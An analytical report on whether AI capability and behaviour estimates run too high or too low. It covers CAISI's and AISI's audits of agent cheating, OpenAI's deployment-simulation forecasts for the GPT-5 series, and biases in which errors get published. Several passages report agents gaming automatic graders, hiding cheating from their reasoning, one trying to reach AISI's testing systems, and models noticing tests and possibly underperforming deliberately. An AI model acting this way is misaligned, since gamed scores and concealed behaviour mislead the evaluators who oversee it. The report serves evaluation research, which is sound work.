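METR reviews attempts for cheating before it publishes a time horizon. Other testers have looked for cheating in evaluations they had already run. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe one such search by CAISI, a US government centre. CAISI used an AI reviewer to search its old transcripts, and people checked every case of successful cheating the AI reported.

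CAISI found two kinds of problem. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information it would not have in real life, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the task. The last column below is calculated from CAISI's counts and assumes that the model would have failed every affected task without the shortcut.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Cases | Most this could have added to the score |
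|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 7.5 points for GPT-5, 2.5 for o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix | o3: 2 | 0.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the problem | o4-mini: 5 | 1 point |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several tasks and five models | 6.7 points per task |

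In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and prove it by causing a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request designed to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with a stream of random data. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so GPT-4o got credit. This result might be just as useful to an attacker, but it isn't evidence that the model can exploit the flaw.

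CAISI's examples give the number of tasks on which models cheated but not corrected scores. Judging by those counts, corrections would probably have been small on the two larger benchmarks. Corrections matter more on CVE-Bench, where each task is worth almost seven points and several models found the same loopholes. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports that agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's developers closed two such loopholes.

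Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. Every model that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each edited the test files in one or two tasks. This had no effect because the scoring system restores the original files before running them. Counting attempts would therefore exaggerate how much cheating inflated the scores. However, CAISI's reviewer may have missed some successes, so the true inflation could be larger than the table suggests.

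AISI's audit led to no corrections. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined on its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, but its staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing any result. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no cheating went undetected in the results it reports. If so, cheating adds no error to AISI's published scores, including those from its larger token budgets.

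Outsiders can't check this, and AISI itself finds cheating difficult to detect. Its automatic monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats the rates it found as lower bounds. Asking the models doesn't work well, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In one misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tries to cheat, but it expects that stronger models may find ways of cheating that are harder to spot. In that case, undetected cheating would raise the newest models' scores the most.

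No single correction would repair an old SWE-bench Verified score, because some of the benchmark's flaws raise scores and others lower them. Its public fixes can raise a score, as they did in o3's two cases. A model may also remember a fix from its training. CAISI treats that as a separate problem, and a search of the logs would probably miss it, because the model would not need to look anything up. Tests that reject valid fixes lower the score. METR's maintainers rarely came across such tests, but the three projects they reviewed may not represent the rest of the benchmark. Removing the leaked solutions without repairing those tests would make the score too low, and doing the reverse would make it too high.

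## OpenAI's forecasts of model behaviour, checked against production data

METR found the mistakes in its time horizons by rechecking numbers it had already published. A developer can also record a forecast before releasing a model and later compare it with what users encounter. OpenAI has done this for unwanted behaviours such as inventing facts or writing abusive messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation, and reports how well it worked on the GPT-5 series.

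These forecasts concern a model's propensity rather than its capability. A model that can write abuse may do so in only one reply in 2,000. The study matters for capability estimates because OpenAI made numerical forecasts and measured the outcomes in the same way, so each error is clearly an overestimate or an underestimate.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes identifying information automatically, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
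2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. A separate AI grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies to users.

Suppose the grader flags 50 of 200,000 simulated replies as hateful, which gives a forecast of 25 per 100,000. If the grader later flags 39 per 100,000 real replies, the forecast was too low by 14 per 100,000. Using the same grader for both counts removes some of its error from the comparison. If it misses half of the hateful replies in both sets, the ratio of forecast to outcome is still right, although each true rate is twice the measured one.

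The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or corner-cutting, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The data did not include business accounts, the coding product Codex or any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not hold for those uses.

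### Fixing the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance

A forecaster who already knows the outcome can unintentionally choose the time period, grader instructions or software version that makes the forecast look most accurate. This would make the errors look smaller and could hide a tendency to guess too low or too high. To prevent this, OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests on a public research site on March 6, 2026.

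The main analysis uses new forecasts instead of the ones from March. After GPT-5.4 came out, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered these forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It therefore could not have fitted them to the results, but the forecasts were not made before release.

Williams and colleagues did know the outcomes when they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the other methods, which they found after seeing the results. One was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison, and Williams and colleagues report the corrected results.

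The team analysed GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. GPT-5, the first in the series, only supplied the conversations for the GPT-5.1 forecasts, so the forecasts that can be checked are for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. There are 60 of them, covering 20 behaviours per model, and only the 20 for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI first compared how well the simulation and its standard tests predicted whether each behaviour would become more or less common with the new model. The standard tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the standard tests 54%.

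The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the standard tests in 54%, but not that there were only 13 cases. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the standard tests in seven. Three of the standard tests' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the tests predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the standard tests in seven. Over all 27 cases, including small changes that are hard to predict, the simulation was right in 20 and the standard tests in 16. The simulation is probably better, but the gap is less certain than the percentages suggest.

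OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others.

On GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of 20 behaviours, and the registered test showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate on 8, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

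### An error measure without a sign

The factor of 1.5 is a symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast f and a realised rate r, it is

error = the larger of f/r and r/f

Suppose the realised rate is 10 per 100,000. Forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5, so they score the same on the symmetric measure. But the forecast of 15 would have made the developer more careful than necessary, while the forecast of 6.67 would have left it with more misbehaviour than it expected.

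Williams and colleagues publish the forecast and the realised rate for every GPT-5.4 behaviour, so readers can see the direction of each error. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was exactly right. The table lists, in flagged replies per 100,000, every forecast that was off by a factor of about 1.4 or more.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Realised | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
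| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | Too low, 21 times |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | Too low, 3.5 times |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | Too low, 3.0 times |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | Too low, 2.5 times |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | Too low, 2.2 times |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | Too low, 1.7 times |
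| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 5.2 | Too low, 1.7 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | Too low, 1.6 times |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | Too low, 1.6 times |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | Too high, 1.5 times |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 | Too high, 1.5 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | Too high, 1.4 times |

The 12 to 7 split is weak evidence of a systematic lean, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence, because all nine errors above a factor of 1.5 were too low. Forecasts averaged about two-thirds of the realised rate (geometric mean), or a little under four-fifths without the calculator case.

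The tendency to underestimate was clearest for disallowed content, where eight forecasts were too low and two were too high. Of the forecasts for the other nine behaviours, four were too low and five were too high, although three of the four low ones were off by more than a factor of two.

Rates for nine kinds of disallowed content are also available for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across all three models, 18 of the 27 forecasts were too low, eight were too high and one was exact. The harassment forecast was too low for each model, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The 27 forecasts share the same software, so they are not independent evidence.

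### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. The overall ratio then splits into two parts:

forecast / realised = (forecast / same-model simulation) × (same-model simulation / realised)

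The first part reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects flaws in the simulation. The two can cancel out. If the old conversations double a forecast and the flawed simulation halves it, the forecast looks perfect.

Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator use. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation also underestimated harassment by an older model, GPT-5.1. In a simulation based on GPT-5.1's own conversations, 34.2 replies per 100,000 were flagged, compared with 70.4 in real use. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem it has since fixed.

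An error that repeats in this way is fairly easy to correct. A developer that knows its harassment forecasts are a little over half the real rate can multiply them by 1.8. It can also compare simulations of the new and old models, which largely cancels the flaw they share. OpenAI made this comparison in July to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content. Someone who sees only the symmetric error can't make either correction.

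The realised rate also changes over time. For the median behaviour, it varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model may explain some of this variation. A forecast could therefore be too low for one fortnight and too high for the next.

### Rare behaviours, tools and models that notice the test

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Estimates near the limit are also noisy. If the GPT-5.4 forecast used about 200,000 conversations, its figure for extremist content came from roughly two flagged replies. The most dangerous uses of a model are probably much rarer than that, so the method provides little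 evidence about them.

A simulation also has to reveal behaviours that nobody has thought to count. The only new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT over the period was calculator use, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit would have caught it before release, but this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the team showed it only in retrospect.

Testing models that use tools is harder, because an unreleased model working on real files and networks could do the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding work inside OpenAI, a second AI model therefore simulates the response to each command. At first, an AI judge asked to tell a real session from a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the second model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples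 of past responses and read-only network access.

That realism may not last as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, against 73 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, though this check would miss any awareness that a model didn't write down.

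Noticing a test does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Those tests overstated misbehaviour, whereas the GPT-5.4 simulation mostly understated it.

OpenAI could not check the forecasts it published for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.6 system card says the simulation had changed so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the earlier forecasts, "making it infeasible to fairly validate them". The card's median error factor of 1.2 comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. It leaves out any error from changes in what users ask, so it isn't an improvement on the earlier 1.5. The fifth step of the method, repeating the same fixed measurement after release, is meant to keep forecasts checkable.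 OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future system cards.

### What a similar test of capability forecasts would need

A capability forecast would have to attach a number to a definite claim. A tester might predict, for example, that an outside team with 50 million tokens per attempt and three months to improve its scaffold will complete 40% of a private set of 100 hacking tasks. If the team completes 52%, the signed error is −12 points. OpenAI instead gave a category, rating Sol's hacking ability High but not Critical, which is partly why the Hugging Face break-in did not show whether the rating was wrong. A range around the number would also help show whether a 12-point miss is surprising.

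Outcomes would be much harder to obtain for capability forecasts than for forecasts of behaviour. OpenAI can collect its models' replies to users every day, but no similar data shows the best a model can do. Attackers who succeed may keep quiet, and those who fail seldom tell anyone. When making the forecast, the tester would need to commit to a second test with a fixed date and budget, and to publishing the result even if the score has not changed. Without that commitment, most of the later evidence would come from people getting more out of the model than expected, so nearly every recorded error would be an underestimate.

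The two tests would also have to be comparable, and the tester would have to decide beforehand how to count cheating. METR's time horizon for Sol was so uncertain because it depended on how cheating was counted. If the tester improves its method between the two tests, it can run the old method alongside the new one, which would have kept the GPT-5.5 forecasts checkable.

Checking a forecast of the model's effect in typical use would require a separate outcome, such as the result of a randomised trial. The nearest examples are the overoptimistic predictions by specialists outside the companies for METR's programming trial and the laboratory trial with novices. Outsiders can also forecast behaviour, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44.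 Checking those forecasts still required OpenAI's production data.

Each forecast should have a simple baseline for comparison, such as the previous model's score or a continued trend, because OpenAI's simulation did no better overall than assuming no change. The published error should also show whether the forecast was too high or too low.

Detecting a tendency to forecast too low or too high would also take many forecasts. If 70% of errors were truly underestimates, a tester would need about 47 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Twenty forecasts about one model from one piece of software provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones, because a single flaw can skew them all in the same direction. A developer would probably have to register several estimates with every release for some years, or pool its results with other developers.

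## Why the published record may lean one way

OpenAI registered some of its forecasts of model behaviour before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In most other cases, somebody chose to re-examine a model and then judged the result worth publishing. Those decisions can make the published record lean one way even if testers err equally in both directions.

Suppose testers publish 100 estimates, of which 30 are too low, 30 are too high and 40 are about right. Outsiders later publish evidence on half of the low estimates, a tenth of the high ones and a twentieth of the accurate ones. The public record then contains 15 underestimates, three overestimates and two confirmations. A reader would see five times as many underestimates as overestimates, although the testers erred equally often in both directions. Someone who knew the publication rates could correct for this, since 15 ÷ 0.5 and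 3 ÷ 0.1 both give 30. Nobody knows the real rates, but one can often tell in which direction a particular kind of selection skews the record.

### Repeat tests use more effort than first tests

People seldom repeat a test with a smaller budget or a worse scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues raised token limits far above the usual ones and counted a task as solved if any answer was right, so a model's score could only rise or stay the same as its budget grew. A study like this can show that an earlier score was too low or about right, but never that it was too high. This is a sensible way to look for a model's best achievable performance, and the errors it finds are real. But we can't use a count of such studies to estimate how often tests give scores that are too high.

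Some repeat tests find almost no gain. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how researchers recorded two models' token use and worked out what each would have scored with smaller budgets. Model F managed its tokens better than Model E and reached a limit of 2.5 million on only 19% of its failed attempts at the Cybench hacking puzzles. Although Model E regularly ran out of tokens, a much larger budget barely improved its success rate on Cybench, apparently because it spent the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution. So testers can't assume that an attempt would have succeeded with more tokens just because it reached the limit.

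That result is public because the researchers were studying budgets and had reason to report whatever they found. A tester who doubles a budget, sees no change and keeps the old figure has much less reason to write about it.

### Keeping only the best score

A later score can also be higher by luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and a test has 40 tasks, each of which works like a coin toss. The standard error of one run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 points. If four teams each run the test once, the best of their four scores will on average be 1.03 standard errors above the true rate:

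50 + 1.03 × 7.9 ≈ 58%

If only the best score, 58%, becomes public, a first tester who correctly reported 50% appears to have underestimated the model by 8 points, even though neither the model's ability nor anyone's testing method has changed.

| Independent runs | Average best score, 40 tasks | Average best score, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 51% |
| 4 | 58% | 53% |
| 10 | 62% | 54% |

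The coin-toss assumption exaggerates the effect when every team uses the same tasks, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. If it solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, the standard error falls to 4.7 points and the best of four runs scores about 55% on average.

Keeping the best of four whole runs is different from giving a model four attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of four succeeds 94% of the time. An attacker who can recognise a success gets that benefit. Nobody can use the extra 8 points from a lucky run, because the same setup would average 50% again on new tasks.

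Either kind of best score is misleading when compared with a single run. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, argues that a best-of-several score shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as a single-attempt score at a fixed budget. Part of the gap between them comes from the extra computation.

Keeping the best score makes the other test look too low, whether that test came earlier or later. If Anthropic had published only Claude Opus 4's best-of-30 score of 81% on biology questions, and not its average of 45%, an outsider who later gave the model one attempt per question would have seemed to show that Anthropic's estimate was too high.

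### Surprises and confirmations

People are more likely to publicize a model's new abilities than its continued limits. OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript, but few people would bother to post that a model still can't do something. Journals and news outlets have similar incentives, so evidence that an estimate was too low is probably more likely to reach the public than evidence that it was right. This is an inference from incentives, because unpublished confirmations are hard to count.

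One successful demonstration can show within days that a model does more than its developer said, whereas a trial with people takes months to run and more months to publish. The Hugging Face break-in happened within days of GPT-5.6 Sol's system card. Most of the evidence available soon after a release will therefore be the kind that can reveal an underestimate, and evidence of overestimates will arrive when the model is already old.

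Secrecy hides estimates that were too low as well as those that were too high. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know how their models did on internal tests but don't disclose much of it. It adds that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work. A developer would have reason to keep quiet if it privately found that its model was more dangerous than it had announced, or that it had advertised an inflated score.

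### Studies of older models

The medical trial, the first programming trial and the laboratory trial with novices used models from 2024 to mid-2025, which are old by October 2026. Readers who want to know whether tests of current models are too optimistic have to rely on these results, which may make current models look less useful than they are.

*Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measured how far the models tested in academic studies in general trail the best models of their day. The researchers began with 112,303 records of papers that mentioned language models, most of them published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested a named model and reported a quantitative result. The researchers then compared the strongest model each paper tested with the strongest one available at the time, using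 Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points per publication year and ranged from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to nearly 13 in education.

The size of the lag depends heavily on when the tests took place. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if testing happened on the day of publication and 3.83 if it happened a year earlier. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52. All of these estimates show a lag, but the typical lag may be only about a third of the headline figure. However, authors who record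 their test dates may also take more care to use recent models.

Some papers were much further behind. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of those named such a model. Most of the rest mentioned only "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the true number could be well below 810.

Testing an old model matters less if the paper makes clear which model it tested, but an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A reader who sees that "AI" failed at a medical task may decide that a developer's high score for its newest model was too optimistic, even though the model that failed was two years older. That failure doesn't show whether the developer's score was too high or too low, because the two results concern different models.

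The lag can also make estimates look too low. Suppose a 2025 paper tests a 2023 model and reports that language models can't interpret heart traces, and a 2026 model then does it well. Anyone who counts the paper as the earlier estimate will record it as too low, although it may have been accurate about the 2023 model.

Papers with negative conclusions did not use models further behind than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to +0.20. This makes it less likely that outdated models are the main reason for pessimistic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study, so their analysis doesn't show whether the pessimistic results would hold for newer models.

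### Ordinary users and safeguards

Testers are usually better at using models than the people in the programming and medical trials were. An estimate of the best a skilled user could achieve will look too high if someone compares it with results from ordinary users.

The same score can be too high for one user and too low for another. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers can probably outperform amateur attackers, who lack expertise and money, but may not match a hostile state. Testers may also have advantages that outsiders lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model for dangerous skills or access to a version without safety training, but only while the developer keeps the model from being stolen.

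Like unskilled users, safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is, because people who try the public version may mistake its refusals for a lack of ability. Safeguards also prevent some attacks that would have shown that an estimate was too low. They don't stop every attack, as the espionage campaign with Claude showed, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. But because safeguards do stop some attacks, the known cases of misuse show only part of what the models could have done for attackers.

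### Models that nobody revisited

Nobody has rechecked most estimates. METR's January 2026 revision skipped more than half of its earlier models, including some that had been far from the best of their time. METR gave old and new figures for seven models, and only the two oldest had been overestimated. If weaker models were generally more likely to be overestimated, rechecking mainly the strongest would miss many of the overestimates. But seven models are too few to establish that pattern, and the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March had inflated the horizon estimates for strong models.

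Testers may never be able to run a withdrawn model again. They can still search its old logs, as CAISI did when it looked for cheating. A log search can reveal that a model got credit for a task it didn't solve, or that it failed because the task was faulty, but not how it would have done with a better scaffold.

### Ratings set high as a precaution

The hardest ratings to check are those that developers set high because they could not rule out a danger. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent, and both added stronger safeguards. If no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable of an attack may have tried.

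A year without a known attack is only weak evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a dangerous model without safeguards would lead to a known attack in 2% of years, and that safeguards prevent nine out of ten of those attacks. With safeguards, the dangerous model would go a year without a known attack 99.8% of the time, compared with 100% for a harmless model. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that to about 49.95% after such a year. Even if the model had no safeguards, they should lower it only to about 49.5%.

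A precautionary rating that was too high will probably never be recorded as an overestimate, but one that was too low can be recorded as an underestimate after a single attack. This pushes the published record towards apparent underestimates, however careful the developers are.

Tests with the safeguards removed could help show whether the precautions were necessary. The laboratory trial with novices was one such test, but its results were too uncertain to show that the precautions were unnecessary. Models that anyone can download offer another comparison because, as Bengio and colleagues note, people can remove their safeguards more easily and use them where nobody is monitoring. Once such a model is as capable as the one that prompted the rating, safeguards can no longer explain a lack of attacks. However, without monitoring, some misuse would go unnoticed.

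### The case that fixed-budget tests err low

Selection determines which errors become public, but the tests themselves may also lean one way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the clearest mechanism for this. A token cap can turn a success into a failure, but not the reverse. AISI's results with larger budgets suggest that this error grows as models improve if the cap stays the same. AISI's simple scaffold also lowers scores, according to the institute's May post, and better software could raise them further.

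The argument applies mainly to work in which a model can check its own progress, and it covers only one source of error. Another is cheating, which raises scores, and a longer attempt gives a model more chances to cheat as well as to succeed honestly. The UK AI Security Institute checks its transcripts by hand, so its case is stronger for its own scores than for scores straight from an automatic grader.

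### The case that tests can show an ability but not its absence

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because a model that fails might succeed with better software, further training or a new way of using it.

Their main example is the Meta hacking benchmark on which scores rose sharply after Google's Project Naptime. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the earlier and later results came from the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. It exploited 5% of one class of memory bugs in the original test, 71% with Naptime's software and one attempt, and 100% with the software and several attempts.

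If a model fails 300 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 1% (3 divided by the number of attempts). But this limit holds only for the tools and prompts the tester used. GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% score may have been accurate for its setup, but it was 66 points below what the model could do in a single attempt.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle rule out misuse by a particular group, if the testers are better than that group at getting results from the model. They don't think this works for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester brought out, or deliberately do badly on the test.

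A lower bound on a model's performance can be false if the model cheated or remembered the answer. But if the successes are genuine, underestimates are much easier to prove than overestimates. Most proven errors would therefore be underestimates even if half of all estimates of best achievable performance were too high.

Barnett and Thiergart also suggested, very tentatively, that future models might need less special software to show their abilities, particularly when working as agents. The hacking results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 fit this suggestion, because specialised systems beat plain Codex by less than 10 points. If the trend continues, errors from weak scaffolds should shrink while errors from small token budgets grow.

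### The case that tests predict real use poorly in both directions

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world performance the evaluation gap. They say tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is, because real tasks are more complicated. They also warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected, since models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

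The first claim is about typical use and the second is about best achievable performance, so both can be true. The report has firmer evidence for the first. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar. For the second, the report relies more on what could happen and on experiments in which models underperformed on purpose. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so it doesn't include the Hugging Face break-in.

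Average scores are part of the problem. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares them to knowing that a high jumper cleared 85% of attempts without knowing the height of the bar. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a score of 50%. In a job where 80% of the tasks are hard, it would succeed 26% of the time, so the score was 24 points too high. In a job where 80% are easy, it would succeed 74% of the time, so the score was 24 points too low.

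To avoid this error, both employers would need the separate scores for easy and hard tasks, not a better model or more effort from the testers. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to use than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people can keep the weaker system away from the tasks it gets wrong.

### No count of errors by direction

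There appears to be no systematic count of how many capability estimates turned out too low or too high. The closest substitutes are small or measure something else. Williams and colleagues published the direction of 20 registered forecasts, but those concerned unwanted behaviour in a single model. METR's revisions cover the calculation of one measure. Gringras and Salahshoor recorded whether papers reached positive or negative conclusions, but not whether those conclusions were right, and they warn that distance from the frontier does not measure distance from the truth.

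Adding up well-known cases would not fill the gap, because they are selected in the same way as the 15 underestimates and three overestimates in the first example. A fair count would start from a list that records each estimate when testers publish it, whether or not anyone later questions it. Researchers would then choose estimates from the list at random and retest them under rules fixed beforehand. In the first example, a random sample of 20 would contain on average six underestimates, six overestimates and eight accurate estimates.
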